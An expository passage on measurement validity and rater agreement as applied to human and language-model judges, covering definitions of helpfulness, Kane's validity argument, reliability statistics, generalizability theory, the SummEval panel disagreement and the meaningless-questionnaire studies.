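Companies that build chatbots often ask judges how helpful a reply is, but researchers define helpfulness in different ways. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses a ten-point scale for how direct, clear, complete, relevant and logically organised an answer is. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines helpfulness as assisting users in achieving their goals, so a correct answer can be unhelpful.

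Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "My flight leaves at 9:00 and my train reaches the airport at 8:50. Which platform does the train go from?" Reply A is "Platform 4", which is correct. Reply B is "You will miss that flight. Take the 6:40 from platform 2 instead."

One team defines a helpful reply as one that answers the question. Its rating guide awards one point each for addressing the question, answering it correctly and in full, and being clear. Reply A gets 3 out of 3. Reply B gets only the clarity point because it leaves out where the original train goes from.

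Another team defines a helpful reply as one that helps the person do what they are trying to do. Under its guide, a reply earns one point for suggesting a step the person can take, one if that step would achieve their aim, and one for mentioning any obstacle they have missed. Reply A gets 1 and reply B gets 3.

The judges on both panels can follow their guides perfectly and still rank the replies in opposite orders. Most people would probably prefer the second definition here, but it requires judges to guess what the person wants, and they may guess wrong. For example, reply B is just annoying if the train arrives in the morning and the flight leaves in the evening.

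The gap between definitions also appears in real ratings. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between how helpful ordinary readers found advice and the researchers' own scores for how well it served the user's goal. The paper takes this as a sign that the researchers' scoring captures something ordinary readers care about. It probably does, but the two rankings share only about 18 per cent of their variation. Some of the unshared variation is presumably noise in the readers' ratings.

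Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, tested how definitions affect ratings by asking 354 people in the United States to rate six news articles each, from a pool of 300, for several kinds of bias. For linguistic bias, each participant received one of three definitions based on the research literature. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.77 among people looking for biased word choice, 3.40 among those looking for grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 among those looking for demeaning labels. An editor who investigates sets of articles averaging over 3.2 would investigate these under the first two definitions but not the third. Extra explanation and examples affected ratings much less than the choice of definition did. The differences between definitions were also much smaller for political bias, where the averages were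 within 0.19 points of one another. People given the same definition often disagreed about an article.

When the judge is a language model (a model judge), it may also disregard the definition and rely on whatever notion of the concept it acquired in training. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including protest and hate speech. One published definition of protest excludes labour strikes, while another includes them. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing the rules. Changing the definition altered between 2.9 and 61.0 per cent of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while rewording altered between 1.4 and 22.2 per cent. In every comparison, the effect of changing the definition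 was 1.8 to 7.0 times as large as that of rewording, so the models were responding to the definitions at least to some extent.

Mamaev and colleagues point out that the figure of 61.0 per cent is misleading. It comes from one model's labels for fake news. The texts were single sentences, but some of the definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, and under most versions of the definition the model gave nearly every text the same label. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) draw on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers to list five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, subjectivity, impossibility and the identity of the judges. They stress that problems which look alike in the labels can need different remedies. For example, more training will not help a judge who needs to know who published a text but sees only one sentence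 of it.

### Leaving something out and letting something in

Once the construct is defined, we can say how a score falls short of it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two basic faults. Construct underrepresentation means the score leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick thought every assessment suffers from both.

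Wallach and colleagues describe two omissions that reviewers might notice in the list of demeaning patterns. The list leaves out common slurs, so a reply full of them could score zero, the same as a polite one. It also leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which someone without a disability could easily take for a compliment. Experts make such omissions too. In 2000, the sociologist Pamela Paxton pointed out that several well-known scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions of democracy, but considered only whether men could vote when they classified countries.

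The opposite fault is common when people compare answers from language models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both human and model judges tend to favour answers with fake references or elaborate formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) has a guide for rating replies to people in distress, which warns judges not to give a high score for helpfulness just because a reply is long. The warning is sensible, but including it doesn't show that the judges followed it.

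Irrelevant influences can make a score too high or too low. Messick's examples are a knowledge test whose difficult wording makes poor readers' scores too low, and a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know, which makes their scores too high. Suppose an essay's argument deserves 6 out of 8, but a teacher takes off 2 points for bad handwriting. A neater essay whose argument deserves 5 then scores one point higher.

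People often disagree about which influences on a score are irrelevant. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematical ideas is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics treated it as part of a broader ability that it called mathematical power. The rating guide in *VIBE-Bench* requires emotional support for a top score in helpfulness, and a user who only wanted practical advice might call that contamination. Data on the scores can't settle these disagreements, because they are about how to define the quality being measured.

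### Checking the guide and the judges

Content evidence concerns whether the rating guide covers the definition and nothing else. Researchers usually get it by asking experts what is missing and what does not belong. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* reports that more than 50 experts from 13 countries used the Delphi method, as COSMIN did, to settle the contents of a checklist for rating how well staff set up a surgical robot.

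Researchers disagree somewhat about how informal this checking can be. Wallach and colleagues think it is worth asking a colleague whether a guide looks reasonable (known as face validity), as long as other evidence supplements the answer. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, discourage the term and compare superficial impressions to judging a car's speed by its colour. But they also say that some of what people call face validity is content evidence. A colleague who notices that the guide omits slurs has provided content evidence.

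*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric, one prepared from a published paper and two generated by OpenAI's o3 model using different methods. An expert spent about 15 hours examining them with a worksheet and gave each a score of 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, another expert gave the definition prepared from a published paper a 2, and gave the model's two definitions a 4 and a 1. This is too little evidence to rank the methods, because there was only one expert per concept and both were co-authors. Putting a paper's prose into a rigid format may also have made it less clear. Still, the scores suggest that researchers should not assume a definition is clear just because it has been published.

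A guide can satisfy every expert and still have no effect on how judges score, so the college also needs evidence about how judges reach their scores, which psychometricians call response-process evidence. One source is the think-aloud interview, in which a judge says whatever comes to mind while scoring. If a teacher says "three full pages, she's made an effort", the college learns that the teacher may be treating length as a sign of effort, which it could not have learned from the guide. Messick thought that studying the processes behind responses directly possibly gave the most illuminating evidence of all.

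Written explanations are easier to collect. They can be useful, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid because the patient straightened a blotter. But judges who know that they should ignore length are unlikely to mention it, even if it sways them. An explanation that refers only to the criteria in the guide is therefore weak evidence that the judge used only those criteria.

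Reading times can expose judges who don't read. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word essay takes five minutes, so a score that arrives after 20 seconds cannot be based on the whole essay. Checking reading times would have caught the teachers who rated their students' old schools from the cover sheets. Less extreme times are harder to interpret. Participants in the experiment by Wessel and colleagues spent an average of 176 seconds on their first article and 103.5 seconds on their sixth. Their ratings did not drift over the six articles, which is reassuring, but we can't tell from the times alone whether people were getting better at the task or starting to skim.

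Wessel and colleagues also recorded how often participants reopened the definition. Participants did so about 21 per cent of the time for linguistic bias and for context bias, but only 6.5 per cent of the time for gender bias and political bias. The researchers suggest that people rely more on a definition when the concept is less intuitive. That seems plausible, and it means people rating political bias may have used their own idea of it. The results for context bias fit this explanation less well, because participants reopened that definition often but the choice between definitions made little difference to their ratings.

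Researchers can test a model judge on a definition before giving it anything to label. When Mamaev and colleagues did this, each of the three models correctly answered at least 48 out of 50 questions on the definitions of protest and assassination. A model that can state a rule may still fail to apply it, so they also needed the experiment with competing definitions.

### Kane's chain from a judgement to a decision

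Michael Kane's approach brings these kinds of evidence together by asking what each step from a judgement to a decision assumes. Suppose a company asks its current chatbot and a new version the same 100 questions. A panel uses the guide based on users' goals to rate each reply out of 3. The new version averages 2.4 and the current one 2.1, so the company plans to release the new version. Kane usually divides such reasoning into four inferences, which Cook and Hatala call scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications.

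The scoring inference is the step from a judge's reading of a reply to a number. It assumes that the guide captures what matters about the reply and that the judges apply it properly. Evidence for checking these assumptions includes expert review of the guide, think-aloud interviews, and records of how the company chose and trained its judges. The inference fails if the new version uses more headings and judges like headings.

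Generalisation goes from these ratings to the ratings other judges would give to replies to other questions. It assumes the panel and the questions are fair samples. The company can test this by checking how far judges agree, how it chose the questions, and whether it used enough of them. Suppose the difference between the two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5 / √100 = 0.15. The observed difference of 0.3 is twice that, so it is probably not due to chance. With 25 questions, the standard error would be 0.3 and the result could easily be due to chance. If all the questions were about cooking, adding more would not show how well the chatbot handles tax.

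Extrapolation goes from the test to the wider attribute, in this case how much the chatbot helps real users. The company has to assume that its judges correctly guessed what users want, and that the test questions resemble real ones. It could ask real users whether they did what they set out to do, and see whether their answers favour the version that scored higher on the test.

The last inference goes from the attribute to the decision. Even if the new version is more helpful, releasing it is only a good idea if the benefit outweighs drawbacks such as slower replies or more bad advice. A trial release to a small share of users is one way to get evidence about these consequences. Cook and Hatala give the example of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but they say that it is no longer widely recommended for screening.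 Its many false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment, so the problem is with using it for screening.

Kane wants researchers to write out this chain, the interpretation-use argument, before they collect evidence. Cook and Hatala compare this to stating a hypothesis before running an experiment, and advise listing the assumptions and testing the most doubtful ones first. Otherwise researchers tend to gather whatever evidence is easiest to get. The study of the surgical-robot checklist sorted its evidence by Kane's inferences and found that the evidence for the last one was the least developed. The evidence supported using the checklist for feedback but not yet for accreditation.

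The number of inferences depends on the claim. *The interpretation-use argument* quotes Kane as saying that the usual four are examples and not a checklist, and *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* notes that he used five for scores interpreted as measures of a theoretical construct. A more modest claim needs fewer. If the company says only that this panel preferred the new version's replies to these questions, it has to defend little beyond the scoring inference. The danger is that it may then advertise a broader claim that it has not defended.

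### How often researchers make the case

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and draw conclusions about abilities such as reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well the creators of benchmarks justify such conclusions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and how its creators supported their claims.

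The reviewers found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness, so about 41 per cent of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers, or about 238, offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. This count was fairly generous, since it included authors who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

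Other results bear on links in Kane's chain. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so most gave readers little help in judging whether a difference would recur with other questions. Extrapolation needs evidence such as a comparison of the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which 31.2 per cent of the papers made.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 per cent of the time. The reviewers had no answer key for judging whether a concept is contested or whether a paper has offered evidence of validity. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

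Education researchers seem to do somewhat better. Bostic describes a project in which more than 40 researchers looked for validity evidence on 1,304 measures used in published mathematics and statistics education research. They found at least one piece of evidence for 74 per cent and none for the other 339. The comparison is loose because these researchers searched the whole public literature on each measure, whereas Bean and colleagues looked only at the paper that introduced each benchmark.

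Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of word problems in school mathematics, in more detail. Its creators called it useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but they are less sure that it supports broader claims about logical reasoning, since the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions had appeared in their training data. If so, some of their score came from memory.

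## Checking whether judges agree, and what agreement does not show

Kane's generalisation step, from one panel's ratings to the ratings that other judges would give, is the easiest part of the chain to check. Several judges score the same cases, and researchers calculate how closely the scores match. This requires no answer key, which helps explain why, as Harvey and colleagues found, annotation teams often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality. Agreement matters because scores that depend heavily on who gave them are of little use. But high agreement does not show that the scores mean what they are supposed to mean, though people often take it as evidence that they do.

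### Agreement on labels and on scores

Suppose two moderators label the same 100 posts as hateful or harmless. Both call 2 posts hateful and 88 harmless. They disagree on the other 10, with each moderator calling five of them hateful. They agree on 90 per cent of the posts, but only 14 of their 200 labels are "hateful", so two labels drawn at random from the 200 would match about 87 per cent of the time.

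Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the judges' disagreement with the disagreement between labels drawn at random:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement = 1 − 0.100 / 0.131 = 0.24

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low figure is fair here because the moderators agreed on only 2 of the 12 posts that at least one of them called hateful. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, makes a similar correction for two judges. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of judges and missing labels. It also works for numerical scores, where a gap of three points counts as more disagreement than a gap of one.

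For numerical scores, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between cases. It has several versions, which can give very different results. Suppose one teacher gives four essays 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The teachers agree perfectly about how the essays compare, so the consistency version equals 1. The absolute agreement version also counts the difference in strictness as error. The variance among the essays is 1.67 and the variance between the teachers is 2, so this version equals 1.67 / (1.67 + 2), or 0.45.

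If both teachers mark every essay and the college wants to find the best essay, consistency is enough. If the college sets a pass mark, or sends each essay to only one of the teachers, it needs absolute agreement.

### Adding judges

A panel's average is more reliable than one judge's score because the judges' errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. The formula follows from the classical equation X = T + E if the judges are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated to one another.

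Let t be the variance of the true scores across cases, and e the variance of one judge's errors. One judge's reliability is R₁ = t / (t + e). Researchers can't observe t directly, but they can estimate R₁ from the correlation between two judges' scores. The two judges' scores have only the true scores in common, so their correlation is also t / (t + e).

Averaging k judges leaves the true scores alone and reduces the error variance to e / k, so the average has a reliability of t / (t + e/k). If we choose units in which t + e = 1, then t = R₁ and e = 1 − R₁. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives:

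Rₖ = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates R₁ at 0.493 for online workers who rated the coherence of news summaries. The average rating of five workers therefore has a reliability of (5 × 0.493) / (1 + 4 × 0.493), or 0.829. With ten workers, this would rise only to 0.907.

Reliability also limits how strongly a panel's average can correlate with anything else. If a model judge's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the model and the average correlate only through the true scores, so their correlation is the model's correlation with the true scores multiplied by √Rₖ. Even a model that reproduced the workers' true scores perfectly would correlate only √0.829, or 0.91, with the five-person average.

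If the other measure is noisy too, the ceiling on their correlation is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this version for models that predict how authentic people find images. Suppose the college's essay scores have a reliability of 0.80 and its first-year grades 0.70. The highest possible correlation between them is then √(0.80 × 0.70), or 0.75, so the observed 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.60 between the true scores.

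The formula above assumes that every case has the same number of ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) avoids this assumption by estimating the noise in each case's average from the spread of its own ratings. To test the method, Cumlin randomly split the raters into two halves in each of four datasets of speech, film and music ratings. In theory, the correlation between the halves should equal the square of the ceiling calculated from one half. It came within 0.01 of that for three datasets and within 0.04 for the fourth. For the film ratings, where some films had 5 ratings and others had hundreds, the standard intraclass correlation was 0.90, but the two halves correlated only 0.73.

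Cumlin then looked at a program that predicts how good listeners will find speech recordings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.873 with the listeners' average ratings overall, against a ceiling of 0.954. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.392, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.701. Noisy ratings therefore explain only part of the poor result.

Cumlin's test assumes that both halves of a panel have similar biases. If all the raters share a prejudice, it becomes part of their true scores and raises both the reliability and the ceiling.

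### Where disagreement comes from

The classical equation puts every kind of error into one term, E. Suppose the college's three teachers mark all the essays in September and again in November. Scores may differ because some essays are better, because one teacher is stricter, or because everyone is more generous in November. These causes can also interact. One teacher may favour certain essays, and an essay about exam stress may seem better to everyone as the exams approach.

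Generalizability theory estimates a separate variance for each of these sources. The researcher decides which count as error for the purpose, then calculates how many judges and occasions would make the error small enough.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the method to model judges using simulated data, so its figures illustrate the method and are not findings about real models. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time. Three models rate how appropriate each request is from 0 to 5. Each model rates every request five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, making 7,200 ratings.

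If a researcher had used only one model and one wording, the five runs would have agreed very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of between 0.91 and 0.94. But this only shows that the model agrees with itself. The variance among requests is 1.089. The largest source of error, at 0.154, is that the models disagree about which requests are better. Wordings that favour different requests add 0.052, particular combinations of model and wording add 0.072, and variation between runs adds 0.108. The generalizability coefficient for a single rating is therefore:

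1.089 / (1.089 + 0.154 + 0.052 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

This figure applies to ranking requests. If the actual score matters, as it does with a pass mark, differences in strictness between models and between wordings also count as error. They add 0.139 to the denominator, giving a dependability coefficient of 0.67.

Averaging over more models, wordings or runs divides the corresponding errors by the number used. Kishore calculates what various designs would achieve:

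| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per request | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Money is much better spent here on running several models with several wordings than on running the same model five times. Likewise, if marking errors come mainly from teachers having different tastes, asking one teacher to mark everything five times will not help much.

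The right coefficient also depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants to describe the judgments of these three models, disagreement between them no longer counts as error, and the generalizability of the last design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. But the researcher then has no grounds for saying that a fourth model would agree.

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) applied the theory to real scores in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Two trained examiners and seven model judges marked 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. The examiners were more reliable overall, but the models were reasonably consistent, especially on stories that students wrote from a set of pictures. Combining human and model scores improved reliability. The sample was small, and newer models have since replaced all seven.

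Kishore also gave the simulated models a bias towards long requests. Their average score still correlated 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters and was almost equal to it overall, so it passed the usual checks on agreement. The bias only showed up when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with length. For each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the models added 0.23 points more than the humans did. Because every model and wording rewarded length, the analysis had counted the bias as a genuine difference between requests, which made the scores look more reliable. Comparing the gap with length only reveals the bias if length affects the human scores less than the model scores.

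### Two reliable panels that disagree

The teachers who rated their students' old schools from the cover sheets would probably have agreed with one another more than teachers who read the essays. SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries, provides a real and less obvious case. Sixteen computer systems each summarized the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five online crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

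Narayanan used these ratings to test six versions of the language model Qwen2.5 as judges. The table shows the reliability of each panel's average and the correlations between the panels and the largest model.

| Quality | Reliability, experts | Reliability, crowd | Experts and crowd | Model and experts | Model and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.040 | 0.57 | 0.030 |
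| Consistency | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.006 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.052 | 0.43 | 0.028 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.072 | 0.59 | 0.073 |

Both panels are reliable by the usual standards, but their scores are almost unrelated. Noise cannot explain this. For coherence, the two reliabilities would allow a correlation of up to √(0.79 × 0.83), or about 0.81, but the actual correlation is 0.04. A researcher validating the same model scores would report an average correlation of 0.55 using the experts and 0.04 using the crowd.

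Using a larger model didn't improve agreement with the crowd either. The six versions ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, with one dip, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts were no better than the model at predicting the crowd's ratings, so the low correlation is hard to attribute to the model.

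SummEval had already reported in 2021 that the two panels' ratings did not correlate, and it relied on the experts. Narayanan also checks what each panel was responding to. People use SummEval to compare systems, so some of the variation in scores should depend on which system wrote the summary. Suppose two systems each summarise the same two articles. If system A gets 4 on both and system B gets 2 on both, all the variation is between systems. If both systems get 4 on one article and 2 on the other, all the variation is between articles, and the ratings don't show which system is better.

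With the real scores, the system accounted for 18 to 34 per cent of the variance in the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality they were rating. It accounted for 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of the variance in the crowd's ratings, compared with an average of 0.9 per cent from sorting 1,600 random scores into 16 groups. The article being summarised accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variance in the crowd's ratings, against about 6 per cent by chance. The crowdworkers were therefore responding consistently to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. They may have liked some articles more than others, but the cause is unknown.

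Narayanan ruled out several simpler explanations. The crowd's ratings hardly correlated with the length of the summary (0.09 at most). The crowdworkers also had not given one overall impression in place of four separate ratings, because their overall average correlated only 0.07 with the experts' average.

The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first-round scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds, so some of their agreement came from seeing each other's scores. This breaks the assumption that raters' errors are unrelated and makes the experts look more reliable than they are. I doubt that it explains the gap between the panels, because even at the first-round alpha, the average of three experts' scores would have a reliability of about 0.68, high enough for a substantial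 correlation with the crowd. But the panels differed in both people and procedure, so we cannot tell from this study which of these mattered. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one set of instructions.

A panel can pass this check and still be wrong, and Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. The systems' summaries varied a lot in length, so a panel that rewarded only length would pass by scoring the systems differently. A perfect panel would also fail the check if the systems were equally good. But the SummEval crowd couldn't distinguish any of 16 different systems, so its ratings are little use for ranking them, however well its members agree.

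Few researchers can run this check on their own data. Narayanan examined 13 collections of ratings that people use to validate model judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to run the check for individual summaries. Many of the others don't identify separate panels, and some merge the ratings into a single score.

### Questions that agree with one another

The questions in a questionnaire can be treated like judges. A patient might rate ten statements such as "I feel low most mornings", and the doctor adds up the answers. Cronbach's alpha estimates the reliability of the total from how strongly the answers correlate. If the questions have equal variances, the Spearman–Brown formula gives alpha, with the number of questions as k and their average correlation as R₁. Ten questions with an average correlation of 0.3 then have an alpha of 0.81, and twenty have an alpha of 0.90.

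Researchers commonly look for an internal consistency of at least 0.7, and the easiest way to reach it is to ask almost the same question repeatedly. Panzeri, Klocek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing measurement validity in clinical and dynamic psychology* that this improves the statistic but tells the clinician less about the patient.

Cronbach's alpha can also be high when a questionnaire measures two different things. Suppose three questions are about worry and three about sleep, and that questions on the same subject correlate at 0.6 and questions on different subjects at 0.1. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is 0.3, so alpha is (6 × 0.3) / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or 0.72, which most researchers would accept.

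Factor analysis would find the problem. It looks for the smallest number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the pattern of correlations. If a single factor explains all the answers, the correlation between any two questions should be the product of their loadings, which describe how strongly each question relates to the factor. Questions with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. No set of loadings on one factor comes close to fitting the worry and sleep questions, but two factors fit them perfectly, so the doctor should not treat the total as a measure of one thing.

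However, factor analysis does not show what a factor is. In 2017 Andrew Maul tested questionnaires he had designed to be meaningless. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) summarises his three studies. In the first, 400 people answered eight questions from a well-known scale about whether people can change their intelligence, with "intelligence" replaced by the nonsense word "gavagai". One statement was "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." Cronbach's alpha was 0.91, and two correlated factors explained 99 per cent of the variance the questions shared. Scores also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original scale.

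Maul then replaced the statements with scrambled Latin filler text, and finally left only the question numbers. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 both times, and one factor explained 92 per cent of the shared variance in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. Maul concluded that researchers should expect results like these from survey data by default and should not treat them as positive evidence of validity.

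Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, think this goes too far. Researchers usually have to work hard to get good results from their questions, and a random set of real questions would rarely produce them. But Maul's questions were almost interchangeable, and interchangeable questions always do well on reliability and factor analysis, which depend only on the correlations among the answers. Rhemtulla and colleagues also suspect that people gave "gavagai" a meaning of their own and answered consistently with it.

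Arias et al. tested this by repeating the first study with 610 people and then asking what they had taken the word to mean. Among the 77 people who read it as intelligence, Cronbach's alpha was 0.97, and scores correlated 0.94 with the real intelligence scale. Among the 109 who read it as personality, alpha was 0.97 and the correlation was 0.65. Among the 114 who gave it no meaning, alpha was 0.55 and the correlation was 0.21. So the questionnaire measured different real beliefs in different people, and the high overall alpha of 0.92 did not show this.

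The objection works less well for another of their experiments, in which 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "ormourse", described them. Cronbach's alpha was 0.89. A single factor fitted the answers almost perfectly, much better than it fitted answers to a real extraversion scale. Further analysis suggested that some respondents chose the middle of the scale throughout, some disagreed with everything, and some answered more or less at random. These habits produced correlations that looked like a common trait. Seven real but unrelated statements, given to the same people, produced no factor, which supports the point that researchers don't get good results from just any questions.

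A good factor analysis therefore shows that the answers have something in common, which may be the construct, a habit of ticking boxes, or a word that people understand differently. The most direct way to find out which is to ask people what they thought the questions meant. *Validity in Psychological Tests* describes researchers who did this for a question about compassion. By the sixth version, 19 out of 20 people understood it as intended.

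### Fifteen common questionnaires

*Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* (Hussey and Hughes, 2020) examined real questionnaires, unlike Maul's deliberately absurd ones. It used data from 81,986 people and 144,496 sessions on a research website. The 15 questionnaires contained 26 scales, including measures of self-esteem, personality and authoritarianism.

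Internal consistency, the property Cronbach's alpha describes, was good in 88 per cent of the scales. All of them gave similar scores when people took them again. The expected factor structure fitted at least tolerably in 73 per cent. But only one of the 26 scales (4 per cent) also passed tests of measurement invariance, which check whether the questions work the same way for different groups. Suppose women are more likely than equally sad men to agree with "I cry easily." A scale containing that question would then make women look sadder than they are. Hussey and Hughes tested for invariance between men and women, and between people above and below the median age of 27.

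The scales tended to fail the tests that psychologists report least often. Hussey and Hughes suggest this may be because researchers drop or reword questions until Cronbach's alpha reaches 0.7 and have little time left for anything else.

The figure of 4 per cent probably makes matters look worse than they are. Schimmack (2019), in *Hidden invalidity of personality measures*, objects that the models left out people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. Many questionnaires include reversed questions, such as "I am rarely anxious", to cancel out this tendency. But the tendency also makes reversed questions correlate less strongly with the others, so a simple one-factor model fits badly even when the total is a good measure. Schimmack's model allowed for the tendency and was a good fit to about 160,000 people's answers to a different personality questionnaire.

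He also reproduced results from the supplement for the Big Five Inventory, a popular personality questionnaire. Its five scales failed the first test of invariance, which checks whether the assumed model fits each group. But they passed 17 of the 20 later tests, which check whether the questions work the same way in both groups. Hussey and Hughes defended the simple models, arguing that most researchers just add up the answers, and said they did not intend a final verdict on any scale.

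I think Schimmack is right that a scale can fit poorly and still be valid, and the gavagai studies show that a good fit doesn't make a scale valid. The invariance tests still matter for comparing men's totals with women's, because Cronbach's alpha can be high in both groups even if the same total means something different in each.

### When low agreement is no fault

Low agreement does not prove that a measure is bad, either. Reliability falls when cases are very similar, as it did for the teacher marking a selective class. It can also be low because a questionnaire deliberately covers unrelated things. Someone assessing an old person's risk of falling might ask about eyesight, sedatives and loose rugs. There is no reason to expect people with poor eyesight to have looser rugs, so Cronbach's alpha will be low, and removing questions to raise it would make the assessment worse. Similarly,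 a panel whose members notice different things may predict grades better than a panel that agrees, as Borsboom's argument implied.

Harvey and colleagues note that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when judges are reporting their own preferences. If six out of ten readers prefer one summary, the most accurate description is that 60 per cent prefer it. Training the other four to agree would raise reliability but misrepresent the readers' preferences. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two widely used datasets of ratings for language models' answers, have a related problem. According to Narayanan, they include only the three most similar ratings out of up to five, which makes the judges look more reliable than they were.

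Low agreement between individual judges can also matter little if we only need their average. If one judge's reliability is 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.8 for the average of 16 judges. That is reliable enough to estimate how a group of readers responds to a poem, but a single judge's opinion is still too unreliable to decide who gets a scholarship.

To tell disagreement from carelessness, researchers can ask the same judges to score some cases again after a few weeks, when they have forgotten their earlier scores. If each teacher's two sets of marks correlate 0.4, and different teachers' marks also correlate 0.4, the teachers are no more consistent with themselves than with one another, and most of the disagreement is noise. If each teacher's own marks correlate 0.9 but different teachers' marks still correlate 0.4, the teachers have stable views that differ. Interviews could show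 whether they have read the guide differently, in which case training may help. If one of them thinks an essay should entertain and the others don't, the college needs to decide what it means by good writing.

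## Estimating judges' errors without an answer key

Agreement statistics describe a panel as a whole, but a college whose teachers disagree will want to know which teachers make mistakes and how often. Agreement is a poor guide to this, partly because it depends, like reliability, on the mix of cases. If two doctors each correctly diagnose 90 per cent of sick patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, Cohen's kappa is 0.64 when half the patients are sick and 0.25 when only 5 per cent are.

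Walter and Irwig (1988) prefer to estimate each judge's error rates directly, and their *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* reviews ways to do this when nobody knows the true diagnosis. If three judges have no common reason to go wrong and still give a case the same label, the label is probably right. A judge who often disagrees with labels that other judges agree on in this way is probably often wrong.

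### Guess, count, update, repeat

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a method for patient records. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of how fit patients were for surgery. If we knew each patient's true category, we could count each anaesthetist's mistakes. If we knew how often each anaesthetist makes each mistake, we could work out which category is most likely for each patient. We know neither, so the method goes back and forth:

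1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true. Count how common each label is and how often each judge departs from it.
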